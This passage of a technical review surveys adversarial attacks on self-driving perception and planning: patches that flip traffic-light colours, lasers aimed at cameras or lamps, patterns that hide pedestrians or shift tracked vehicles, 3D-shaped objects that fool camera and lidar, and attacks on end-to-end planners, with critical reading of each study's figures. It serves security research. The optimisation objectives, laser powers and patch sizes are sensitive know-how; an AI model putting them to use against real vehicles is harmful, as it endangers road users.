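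An appearing attack also needs a pattern that transfers to other models. SIB's poster fooled YOLO v11 in 3% of the simulated scenes, and five chances at that rate would raise its success to only 14%. DiffSign's advantage therefore comes partly from better transfer, and the same image-generation technique might also improve hiding attacks.

The scoring also favours false signs. An observer watching the display counts an appearing attack as successful even if the sign shows up only once, near the end of the approach. This would be true even of a car with no spatial memorization, as long as it displayed the sign long enough for someone to notice. Sato and colleagues' Tesla test did not depend on memory either, because the picture was in front of the car when the stop sign appeared on the display.

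The studies also used different signs, and the DiffSign team tested only two cars. A small selection can be misleading. In the four-car study, Wang and colleagues would have reported a success rate of 33% instead of 6.67% if they had tested only the stop sign function of the vulnerable car.

A better comparison would use the same technique to compute a hiding patch and an appearing poster, then test both on the same cars at normal road speeds. If the poster worked and the patch failed even on cars without spatial memorization, something other than memorization would have to explain the difference.

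### Anonymous cars

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the companies involved and did not name the affected cars. The DiffSign team also hid the brands in its photographs because of its disclosure to the manufacturers. Sato and colleagues, who named the Tesla Model 3, reported the problem to Tesla before publishing.

Leaving car models unnamed protects drivers while a manufacturer works on a fix, but it also makes the results hard to check. Owners cannot find out whether they drive the car that missed the altered stop signs. Other researchers don't know which model to test, so they cannot set out to repeat the result or see whether a software update has changed it.

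## Traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians

Most of the production cars in the 2024 tests kept a stop sign in memory until they had passed it. But a traffic light may change colour before the car reaches it, and vehicles and pedestrians move, so the car has to keep updating the light's colour and their positions. Attackers therefore try to make the software read the wrong colour from a light, or to hide a vehicle or person or make them appear to be somewhere else.

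### How a car finds a light and reads its colour

Many automated cars carry a map with the position of each traffic light. The software uses the map to work out where a light should appear in the camera image, and a detector searches that region. In Baidu's Apollo, a classifier then gives each detected light probabilities for red, yellow, green and black. According to *Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Apollo accepts the most probable colour only if its probability is above a threshold. Otherwise it reports black, which means the state is uncertain. Other systems use a single detector that treats red and green lights as different kinds of object.

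Attacks that hide a traffic light or make a false one appear are less useful against a car that has a map of the lights. If the car finds no light where the map shows one, it can slow down or stop, and it can ignore a light that the map does not show. But the map does not show a light's current colour, so it cannot protect against attacks that make the car misread the colour. A car that reads red as green may drive into crossing traffic, and one that reads green as red may stop in front of the traffic behind it.

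### A patch under the light

A sticker over the lamps would be hard to fit and easy to notice. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, instead put a printed patch directly under the light, where poles often carry posters. In the digital tests the patch was two to three times as wide as the light. They computed it with full knowledge of the detector, using projected gradient descent to minimise

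αC + βB + γV + δG.

C is small when the detector gives the light the false label, and B is small when the detector still draws the box in the right place. V penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. G penalises green areas on the patch, because the detector may otherwise report a green light on the patch itself. The weights α to δ set how much each term counts.

The digital tests used the detectors YOLO v7 and YOLO v8 on four sets of traffic light images. The set with only four labels was the easiest to attack, and YOLO v7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLO v8. Pavlitska and colleagues illustrate these results with example images but give no success rates.

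They then printed patches for a mobile light like those used at roadworks and photographed it from 2 to 10 metres away. A 45 cm patch stopped hiding the red light as the distance grew, while patches of 60 and 75 cm worked about equally well at all distances. With the box term B, the attack changed red to green in digital images, but the printed version only stopped the detector from reporting red. A car with a map would treat that as a missing light.

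The most informative test used an automated Audi Q5 on a closed site in Karlsruhe. The car's software runs YOLO v8 on two camera streams, compares the detections with a detailed map and combines results over time. The researchers computed the adversarial patches using photographs of traffic lights at the site, which gave them an advantage. An 80 cm patch worked best.

On overcast days, the patch could make the software classify a red light as green. The car then kept its speed and ran the light, so the attack succeeded at the system level. Within 7 metres, the software sometimes identified the colour correctly, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres, it always identified the light as red, but by then the car could only stop past the line, inside the junction.

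However, the attack was unreliable. Under a clear, bright sky, the patch lowered the software's confidence only slightly and never changed the colour it detected. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, the unaltered lights overrode the attacked one. The paper does not report the number of runs, and the distances are unclear because it gives the test range as 1 to 7 metres but places the most reliable colour changes further away.

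Pavlitska and colleagues write that they focus on turning green into red, but they report results only for turning red into green. To turn green into red, they would penalise red areas on the patch instead of green ones. Without results for both directions, their experiments cannot show which is easier, but tests with lasers offer some evidence.

### Lasers and the two directions

Yan and colleagues aimed a pulsed laser at the camera. Because of the rolling shutter, each pulse colours only some rows of the image, so a pulse of the right length puts a red or green stripe across the traffic light. The stripe must not be so wide or strong that the detector misses the light. In stationary tests with five cameras and two recognition systems, the detector lost the light in 27% to 35% of cases.

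In *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues aimed a laser at the traffic light instead, so they did not have to track a moving car. In older lights, a reflector behind the bulb scatters the laser beam, and the lens glows as if the bulb were on. A visible laser of 5 milliwatts, about the strength of a presentation pointer, was enough to change some readings indoors. An infrared laser needed up to 100 milliwatts, but people cannot see it.

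| Attack | What the rate counts | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser into the camera, stationary, five cameras | Test cases | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| The same, with a camera sensor thought to be used by Tesla | Test cases | 30% | 86.3% |
| Laser from the roadside into a moving car's camera | Trials | 16 of 38 (42%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Infrared laser into the traffic light, moving camera indoors | Frames | 86% | 100% |

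In the stationary tests, green was easier to change than red. Red was easier to change when an attacker at the roadside aimed by hand, from 40 to 80 metres away, at a car driving at up to 20 km/h. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about 2% of such experiments, so the test conditions probably affect which colour is easier to change.

The error also depends on the recognition model. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues shone the infrared laser into a working traffic light, Apollo's classifier read red as green but never green as red. Autoware's classifier made only the opposite error. An attacker who wants a particular error would have to know which software the car runs.

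The infrared driving test took place in a dim room at 2.6 km/h, and stronger ambient light would probably require a stronger laser. The researchers tested only classifiers, so a detector might have failed to find the traffic light during the attack. They also point out that it is unusual for a traffic light to have two lamps lit at once, so a car could treat this as a warning. Newer LED traffic lights lack the bulb and reflector that this attack exploits.

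Yan and colleagues studied the effect on driving by replaying their best recorded results in a simulator running Apollo. The simulated car began to brake or move within half a second of a change in the reported colour. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction. The simulation shows how Apollo responds when a wrong colour lasts long enough, but not how often a real attack would last that long.

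### Patches that hide vehicles and people

In 2019, Thys and colleagues published the first attack on pedestrian detection, a printed patch that a person held in front of the body. Other researchers printed patterns on T-shirts, allowing for creases in the cloth, or designed whole outfits on 3D models of the body. Vehicle camouflage applies the same idea to a car's paintwork. All of these patterns are meant to hide the person or car from the detector, unlike the shirts with a false stop sign described earlier.

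A pattern that works in ordinary photographs may be much weaker on a road. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) inserted walking figures into 3D reconstructions of real driving scenes. In these scenes, the 2019 patch method had an average success rate of only 23% across three detectors and three driving data sets, even though the attacker had full knowledge of each detector.

Averaging over views can leave a few frames where the detector still finds the person, so *MotionPatch* also penalises differences in detection score between neighbouring frames. If the person scores 0.1 in one frame and 0.6 in the next, the penalty is 0.5, and the optimisation can reduce it only by lowering the 0.6. Those few frames matter if the car has a tracker, because occasional detections can be enough for it to keep following the person.

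In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present AdvAD, a patch intended to work against unknown detectors. They optimise it on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each detector so that neither dominates. They also vary the lighting and viewing angle, and sometimes blank out part of the patch so that the attack does not depend on one small area.

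They measure the result by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most of the objects and reports few wrong boxes. The table gives the mAP on COCO images with a patch at the centre of each object. The plain grey patch is a control, because any patch hides part of the object.

| Patch | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9% | 47.0% | 56.9% |
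| 2019 patch method, computed on YOLO v5 | 25.2% | 33.6% | 37.5% |
| AdvAD, computed on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% |

SSD is the only transfer test for AdvAD, since the attacker had used the other two detectors to compute the patch. AdvAD lowered SSD's mAP by about 25 points compared with the grey patch, and by about five compared with the 2019 method. When Zhu and colleagues computed a patch on YOLO v5 and SSD instead, SSD's mAP fell further, to 21.0%, so including the target detector still helped considerably. Removing the adaptive weighting changed the results by at most 0.4 points.

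Zhu and colleagues also put the patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator and photographed printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They describe the physical success rates as high but give only example pictures, with no rates or distances. They did not connect the detectors to a tracker or brakes, so the results cannot show whether a car would have hit anything.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a patch attack digitally on eight detectors and physically with volunteers, who wore a 24 cm patch 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera. They ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. These distances might suit an indoor security camera, but a car at 50 km/h has to start braking about 14 metres from a pedestrian, where the patch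 looks only about a tenth as wide as it does at 1.5 metres.

### When a lower score does not mean a hidden person

mAP can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a pedestrian is 180 pixels tall and a patch on the chest makes the detector report only the top 80 pixels. The reported box covers 44% of the true one. Under the usual rule, which requires an overlap of 50%, this counts as both a missed person and a wrong box, and the mAP falls. But the car still has a person in front of it and can brake.

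Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, count a person as hidden only if the detector reports no box that touches them. They count an attack on an image as successful if at least one person in it is hidden. A patch computed on YOLO v2 succeeded in 31% to 56% of images against seven other detectors. A patch of random noise succeeded in 17% to 23%, so a substantial part of the effect came simply from covering people up.

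They also tested a patch on a road, where a pedestrian stood still with the patch printed on A4 paper on their chest. A car approached from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h while a phone filmed from inside. YOLO v4-tiny missed the pedestrian for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, starting when the car was less than 4 metres away. With three earlier patches, the longest run of missed frames lasted between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds. The detector reliably found the pedestrian when they held a blank sheet.

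Whether this gap would matter depends on the tracker. A tracker that deletes an object after 60 missed frames would have kept the pedestrian for two seconds, by which time the car had covered almost all of the remaining distance. Apollo's tracker, which deletes an object after six missed frames, would have lost the pedestrian after 0.2 seconds.

Two existing defences did poorly against this patch in driving scenes. NAPGuard, which detects adversarial patches, had an average precision of 99% on the pedestrian photographs it was trained on but only 43% to 58% on four driving data sets. PAD, which blacks out suspected patches, made the attack more successful on two of the four driving sets, partly because it often missed the small patches or covered the wrong part of the picture.

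### Moving an object instead of hiding it

The 2019 attack by Jia and colleagues, described earlier, shifts an object's reported box sideways instead of erasing it, so the tracker follows a false path.

For example, a car ahead might have a bounding box that is 100 pixels wide and stays still in the image. A patch makes the detector place the box 20 pixels too far to the right in one frame and 40 pixels in the next. A simple tracker that extrapolates from these positions predicts a shift of 60 pixels in the third frame. If the attack then stops, the detector reports the true position. The true and predicted boxes overlap by 40 pixels out of a combined width of 160, or 25%. If the tracker requires 30% overlap for a match, it treats the true box as a new object and lets the old track drift to the right.

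Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time once it had fooled the detector in three consecutive frames. Attacks that only erased the detector's bounding box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. With the tracker settings they used, a brief attack can create a false obstacle that the tracker keeps for two seconds, but it can hide a real car for only 0.2 seconds before the car gets a new track. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 28 metres in two seconds and 3 metres in 0.2 seconds.

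The near-perfect rate applies only if the patch produces the right false box in each frame, which is the difficult part. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a printed patch designed to do this. The method first searches for the best place on the back of a vehicle, then computes a pattern that removes the real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

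In digital tests with four detectors and four trackers, *ControlLoc* succeeded 98.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as the 2019 method. With the patch on a real vehicle outdoors, it succeeded 77.5% of the time on average, and the unaltered vehicle caused no errors. In simulated drives with Apollo, the attack caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of cases on average. These collisions and stops, though only simulated, are much stronger evidence of danger than a fall in mAP.

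### What lidar and radar add

Radar measures distances as lidar does, but with radio waves. A printed patch barely changes a person's shape, so either sensor can still detect an obstacle when the camera misses the person. Lidar can also show that the space beside a parked car is empty when the camera system puts a false box there.

The benefit of combining a camera with lidar depends on how the software uses their detections. Suppose the camera normally misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the lidar in 5%. If the car responds when either sensor detects someone, and their errors are independent, it misses the pedestrian in only 0.5% of frames. A patch that makes the camera miss every pedestrian raises this only to 5%, the lidar's own miss rate. But if the car responds only when both sensors detect someone, the same patch makes it miss the pedestrian in every frame.

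A second sensor helps much less with signs and lights. Lidar can confirm that a sign is a flat plate on a pole, but ordinary distance measurements don't show whether it reads 30 or 80. Neither lidar nor radar can detect whether a lamp is red or green. Pavlitska and colleagues mention roadside radio messages as another source of information about lights. These could give the car the colour without the camera.

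An attacker may also target two sensors at once, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) did in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They changed the shape of an object such as a traffic cone, rather than printing a pattern on it, because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's distance measurements. The altered objects went undetected in more than 90% of cases across several object types and sensor-fusion methods. In simulation, a car running Apollo hit the object every time. The attack still worked when the researchers 3D-printed altered objects and recorded them with real cameras and lidar. Adding a sensor therefore protects well against a flat patch but much less against an object designed to fool both sensors.

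## End-to-end driving models: what changes when there is no separate sign reader

The attacks on modular systems made the software output a wrong sign, colour or position. An end-to-end model may output none of these, because it turns camera images directly into a planned path or control values. Most attacks on such models do not involve traffic signs, because the attacker can target the car's movement directly and use any surface in the camera's view.

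Papers in this field use "end-to-end" in two senses. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports an "end-to-end" evaluation of its false stop signs, which tested whether a simulated car with a separate sign recogniser stopped. In this section, the term describes how engineers build and train the model. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides such models into single networks, some of which also process language, and specialised designs that keep separate stages inside one trained system.

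### A path instead of a label

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, set out the attacker's two possible goals side by side. Against a sign classifier f, the attacker looks for a small change d to the image x such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Against a model that returns a steering angle s, the attacker looks for the d that maximises

|s(x + d) − s(x)|, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, but a steering angle is continuous, so researchers have to choose how large a deviation counts as success. Zhang and colleagues use four thresholds, from 3.5 to 28 degrees, and the success rate depends heavily on the threshold. If the model outputs a path, the attacker can shift its points sideways, or further forward so that the car does not brake.

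In an end-to-end model, an attacker can also compute the gradient of the steering or the path with respect to each pixel. In a modular system, attackers usually compute the gradient only as far as the detector's scores, because the later steps include yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete a track.

Without a threshold for recognizing a sign, weak attacks can do more harm and strong ones less. In a toy example, a modular car stops for any sign whose score is above 0.5, so it still stops if a patch lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6. An end-to-end model that has learned to cross the stop line at 40 × (1 − score) km/h would raise its planned speed from 4 to 16 km/h under the same patch. If a stronger patch lowers the score to 0.45, the modular car ignores the sign and continues at 40 km/h, while the end-to-end car slows to 22 km/h. Real networks are far more complicated, and some end-to-end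 models do choose between distinct options.

### One altered stop sign in three systems

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a stop sign to hide it from a detector such as YOLO v5. In a modular system, the patch has to keep the sign off the list of objects that goes to the planner. If the detector finds the sign in enough frames, the tracker passes it on, and a car with spatial memorization keeps it in memory until the junction. A map that lists the sign can also correct the error. If neither the tracker nor the map supplies the sign, the planner receives nothing that would make it stop, even if the camera image clearly shows a stop line.

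In a single end-to-end network, no component separately finds the sign. The patch becomes a transfer attack because the attacker computed it for a different network with a different task. The driving network may also respond to things that usually accompany a stop sign, such as the line on the road or the junction layout. SimLingo, the model in the experiments with patterned shirts, reported stop signs even at a junction with no sign or pedestrian.

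An end-to-end model outputs a path on which the car might stop normally, stop two metres late or only slow down. It produces no sign label that the software could compare with a map or store in memory. Engineers can still check the path and reject one that leaves the road. But a path straight across a junction looks normal unless other software has a record of the stop sign.

UniAD is a hybrid of the two designs. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its five stages: tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting motion, predicting which space other road users will occupy, and planning. Engineers train the stages together. The stages pass on learned features, which are lists of numbers, as well as readable results, so engineers can inspect which objects the tracking stage found. No stage is dedicated to reading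 signs, so a patched stop sign would affect the system mainly through the learned features.

Using the whole image can make an end-to-end model more robust. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that a modular planner cannot use the rest of the scene once the perception module has reduced it to object locations, while an end-to-end model can learn which visual patterns are useful. But a pattern anywhere in the image may then affect the steering.

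### Painted lines and printed billboards

Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, made simulated cars crash by adding black lines to the road. A driver might mistake the lines for skid marks. The team used two models supplied with the CARLA simulator and focused on one trained to imitate human drivers. That model steers using only the current image, the speed and a route instruction.

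These were closed-loop tests, in which each steering error changed the next camera image. The researchers could not compute a gradient through the simulator, so they drove the route, scored the result and tried another pattern. Each drive took 20 to 40 seconds. To save time, they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the position, angle and spacing of the lines to try next.

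The choice of score made a large difference. Summing the steering angles can hide swerves, because a car that steers 10 degrees left and then 10 degrees right to recover scores zero, the same as a car that drove straight. Summing the absolute differences from a normal drive gives 20 instead. The researchers also tried scoring how far the car strayed from its normal path. The table gives the share of 600 simulated drives with each score.

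| What the search maximised | Left turn, wrong lane | Straight road, wrong lane | Right turn, wrong lane | Right turn, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Absolute steering differences | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

The search kept trying variants of patterns that had already worked on the same turn, so the 95.2% collision rate is not the chance that a given pair of lines causes a crash. On the straight road, at most 7.5% of drives ended in a collision, and on the left turn none did.

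Boloor and colleagues also examined which parts of the image most influenced the model. In a normal right turn, it followed the yellow centre line and steered right, with an output of +0.58. With the painted lines present, those lines had the most influence, and the model steered left, with an output of −0.18. The model responded similarly to a kerb in an ordinary left turn, so the researchers suspect that it treated the lines as a kerb.

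Sending the car along a route of the attacker's choice was much harder. The team counted an attempt as successful only if the car took that route without a collision or other violation. Making the car go straight instead of turning right was easiest, and succeeded in 25.9% of attempts. Making it turn left instead of right succeeded in 1.4%, and making it turn left instead of going straight never succeeded.

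The lines existed only in the simulator. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, had already printed an adversarial billboard and tested it on networks that steer from camera images. They computed one picture for all the frames of a drive past, because the network may correct a steering error in one frame in the next. To judge how serious an error is, they estimated how far it would move the car sideways:

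distance = speed × time × sin(steering error).

At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), a steering error of 16.2 degrees moves the car one metre sideways in 0.2 seconds. This estimate is approximate because it treats the steering error as an immediate change in the car's direction.

In DeepBillboard's physical tests, the average steering error ranged from 4.86 to 26.44 degrees. Zhang, Keung and colleagues class DeepBillboard as an offline attack, which means its researchers measured the errors on recorded images. The wrong steering values were not used to control a car, so the results cannot show whether it would have left its lane or recovered.

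In *PhysGAN*, Kong (2020) altered ordinary roadside advertisements and traffic signs and reported average steering errors of up to 19.17 degrees in physical tests. Such an attack doesn't depend on the sign's meaning, so an altered speed limit sign could in principle make the car steer off course even if a human driver or a separate sign reader would still read the number correctly.

### Changing every pixel

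Zhang, Keung and colleagues propose UniAda, a method that changes the whole image, whereas printed attacks can alter only part of it. The change is at most 2 of 255 brightness levels in simulated images and 5 in real ones. UniAda applies the same change to every frame of a video and is meant to alter steering and acceleration at once.

For each control i, such as steering, let Δᵢ be the change in the model's output in the direction the attacker wants. UniAda minimises

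a₁ exp(−Δ₁/β) + a₂ exp(−Δ₂/β),

where β controls how quickly each term shrinks and a₁ and a₂ are the weights of the two controls. (The full formula also divides each term by β.) If acceleration changes quickly and steering hardly at all, the method raises the weight of steering. With one of the models, this increased the average steering error from 22.2 to 29.2 degrees, while the speed error stayed at about 22 km/h.

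The researchers tested three models on 14 short videos, aiming to make the car steer right and accelerate.

| Model | Videos | Average steering error | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 7 simulated | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | 7 simulated | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 7 real | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

In one of the simulated videos, a car stops at a red light. UniAda changed CILRS's steering output by 41.9 degrees and its speed output by 26.3 km/h in this video, without any component having to classify the light as green.

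These are again errors on recorded frames. The speeds were converted from the model's acceleration output, not measured on a moving car. Zhang and colleagues also computed each change on the same video they tested it on, so "universal" here means one change works across 15 to 66 frames of a known scene. MotionTransformer may have done better partly because it also uses optical flow, which the researchers left unaltered. In a car, that flow would normally come from the same attacked images.

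An attacker on the street cannot make changes like these, because they require access to the images as they pass from the camera to the driving model. Someone with that access could replace the images entirely.

### Blur and interference in a closed loop

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route through busy simulated traffic, letting each model's errors accumulate over the whole drive. Both models combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks targeted only the camera images.

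One of the three attacks imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser. Another added coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference in the camera's circuits. The third made small digital changes that lead object detectors to report objects that are not there. The researchers produced all three effects in software, without signs or stickers, and did not use the driving models to compute any of them.

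CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
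| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| False objects, six settings | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |
| Interference, nine settings | 0.3 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |

At 20 frames a second, blurring only about two images a second was enough to cause violations, and the unaffected lidar did not prevent them.

The other results are erratic. With medium interference, Transfuser scored 100 when every fourth frame was affected but 21.6 when only every eleventh was. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously in the normal run that it ran out of time. Most of the scores are exact products of a few penalties, as they would be if each came from a single drive, so one chance collision can change a result by 40%.

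Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the actions the network can take. This is plausible, but the two models differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test Interfuser without the controller.

They also trained a small network to detect the attacks by comparing overlapping views from three cameras and successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it was tested on the same three kinds of attack it was trained on. It would probably be less useful against a printed patch, which is a real part of the scene and looks consistent across cameras and frames.

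### When the model chooses from a list of paths

Many newer planners score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack that exploits this. Suppose a safe path scores 2.10 and one that ends in a collision scores 2.05. An attacker who lowers the safe path's score by 0.03 and raises the other by 0.03 reverses their order, and the planned path changes completely. This brings back a kind of threshold, now between two paths instead of two sign labels.

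The choice of the highest score has no usable gradient. For the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace it with an average of all the paths, in which higher-scoring ones count more. They then push this average path towards dangerous behaviour. One of their three goals makes the car drive on regardless of what is ahead, by maximising

(1/T) Σ xₜ − γ Σ |yₜ|.

Here xₜ is how far forward the car plans to be at step t, yₜ is how far to the side, T is the number of steps, and γ sets how strongly the attack discourages swerving. The other goals are to push the path towards the edge of the road and to cause sudden braking.

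The researchers tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic scenes. In the digital attack, they computed a separate change for each front-camera image, altering every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. In the patch attack, they computed one pattern for all scenes and pasted it onto the image of a nearby vehicle.

| Planner | Score lost, every pixel | Collisions, every pixel | Score lost, patch | Collisions, patch |
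|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 1.0% → 38.4% | 13.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 11.3% → 50.7% | 2.9% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 9.5% → 45.0% | 7.4% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 7.9% → 25.8% | 3.3% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The patch barely affected GTRS-DP, the planner that the digital attack had affected most. A digital attacker can alter the whole image and tailor the change to each one, while a single patch has to work in every scene. But the patch made DiffusionDrive's collisions about ten times as frequent. A patch of random noise raised its collision rate only to 2.2%, so most of the effect came from the computed pattern. The two tests can't have used the same mix of scenes, because their collision rates without an attack differ.

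Neither test shows what would happen on a road. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted the patches into images instead of printing them. NAVSIM is not a closed-loop test, because the planned path does not change what the camera records next. A car that replans several times a second might recover from one bad path. The digital attack took one to two seconds of computation per image, which is too slow for live video.

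The paper's headline success rate of 100% for the digital attack is less informative than the collision rates, because patches of random noise "succeeded" by the same measure in 42% to 55% of cases across all the driving logs while hardly changing the average score.

Comparisons with other digital attacks support the idea that the attacker should target the path. One attack tried to change the features that the network extracts from the image as much as possible, but it did not lower DiffusionDrive's score. Changing these features is therefore not enough if the same path still ranks highest. Another attack maximised the planners' training loss, with the same limit on pixel changes as DERAIL. It lowered the planners' scores by 16% to 45%, compared with 40% to 80% for DERAIL.

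### Adversarial training for a model with stages

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data so that it learns to answer correctly despite the attack. With a sign classifier, the trainer alters the image to make the label wrong. The end-to-end model UniAD has several stages with different tasks, and changes that disturb one stage may have little effect on the planned path.

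The module-wise method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore adds noise at the input of each stage, computed to increase the combined error of all five. It adjusts the weight of each stage's error during training so that none dominates. When the researchers left out one source of noise at a time, the defence weakened most without the noise between tracking and motion prediction. A roadside attacker cannot directly alter the features passed between these two stages, but the result suggests that the connection is a weak point.

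The error measure was the distance between the planned path and the correct one, averaged over the next three seconds. The strongest standard attack tested was AutoAttack, which combines several methods.

| Model | Images | Ordinary model | After module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Unaltered | 1.08 m | 1.28 m |
| UniAD | AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD | Unaltered | 0.73 m | 1.08 m |
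| VAD | AutoAttack | 1.35 m | 1.24 m |

For UniAD, the new training method removed about half of the extra error from this attack but added 20 cm of error on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training worked better against the fast gradient sign method, reducing the error to between 1.30 and 1.47 metres, compared with 1.62 metres for the new method.

The case for VAD, another hybrid model, is weak. Its planning error fell by 11 cm under the strongest attack but rose by 35 cm, to 1.08 metres, on unaltered images. The 1.08-metre figure may be wrong, because the same trained model had errors of only 0.72 to 0.94 metres in several attack tests, and an attack should not reduce the error.

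Zhang and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in CARLA, with a single noise pattern over the camera images.

| Model and measure | No attack | Attack | Attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| UniAD, traffic sign tasks | 18.5% | 17.6% | 27.4% |
| VAD, driving score | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| VAD, traffic sign tasks | 25.6% | 20.0% | 22.7% |

The paper's text gives VAD's last driving score as 26.9 instead of 35.4, which would mean that the training had hardly helped. A more basic limitation is that the ordinary models completed only about a fifth to a quarter of the traffic sign tasks without any attack, so it is hard to measure how many more failures an altered sign would cause.

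### Safer or more exposed?

The main argument that end-to-end models are safer is that they do not depend on a single sign label. DERAIL's patches caused only small losses, while SysAdv made a simulated car with a modular system run the stop sign in as many as ten out of ten drives. This difference is weak evidence for the argument because the attacks targeted different objects. SysAdv's patch was on the stop sign, the one object that mattered, in scenes where the car had to stop. DERAIL's patch was on other vehicles, and many of the scenes may have left room for an imperfect path. Testing the argument would require putting a patch computed for the end-to-end model on a stop sign.

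The large losses from digital attacks are often cited as evidence that end-to-end models are more exposed, but they do not show this, because changing every pixel also defeats separate classifiers and detectors. The lines and billboards are better evidence because they influenced the steering without imitating a sign. But a modular car also has to find its lane, and the Ben-Gurion team's Tesla followed projected lane markings in 2020.

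The lack of checks between stages is a more specific weakness. None of the four planners in the DERAIL tests applied a safety filter after choosing a path, and Bouzidi and colleagues recommend adding one. A carmaker can add such a filter or run a separate sign reader alongside the driving network. With a sign reader, the car could again compare signs with maps and memory, but an attacker could also target the reader with the stickers and posters used against modular systems. A car's exposure to attack therefore depends partly on the software around the network, as Wong and colleagues found.

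None of these studies tests a modular system and an end-to-end model under the same attack. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of work published between 1989 and 2025, notes a general lack of direct comparisons and shared benchmarks for the two designs. A fair test would use the same junction, the same stop sign and the same measure, such as the share of drives in which the car crosses the stop line. It would test each system with an unaltered sign, a plain patch, a patch computed for that system and a patch computed for the other. Without a patch computed for each system, the test would only measure how well one attack transfers.

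### End-to-end models in cars on the road

Papers from 2026 disagree about how far the industry has moved to end-to-end driving. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a transition from modular to end-to-end designs, while Kapse writes that modular designs are in widespread industrial use. Neither paper lists the systems used in production cars.

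Bouzidi and colleagues name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos as commercial-grade examples of the generative technology they attack. But MotionDiffuser is a research method for predicting how road users will move, and Cosmos is a family of models that can generate video for training and simulation. Neither is evidence that a particular car drives with an end-to-end planner.

Tesla is a clearer case, although the description is older. Its 2024 release notes for FSD version 12 described the software for city streets as a single end-to-end neural network. The Ben-Gurion team tested its phantom signs on Teslas four years earlier, so its results may not apply to the newer software. It is also unclear from the description whether a separate module still reads signs for the screen or supplies the speed limit. If so, an observer could not tell from the display whether the driving network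 had responded to a false sign or would stop the car for a real stop sign.

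## Written signs and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems contain a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers hope that a VLM can use general knowledge to handle situations missing from its driving data, such as an improvised sign at roadworks. Because the model can read such signs, an attacker may be able to mislead it with a sign written in plain words.

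### From reading to obeying

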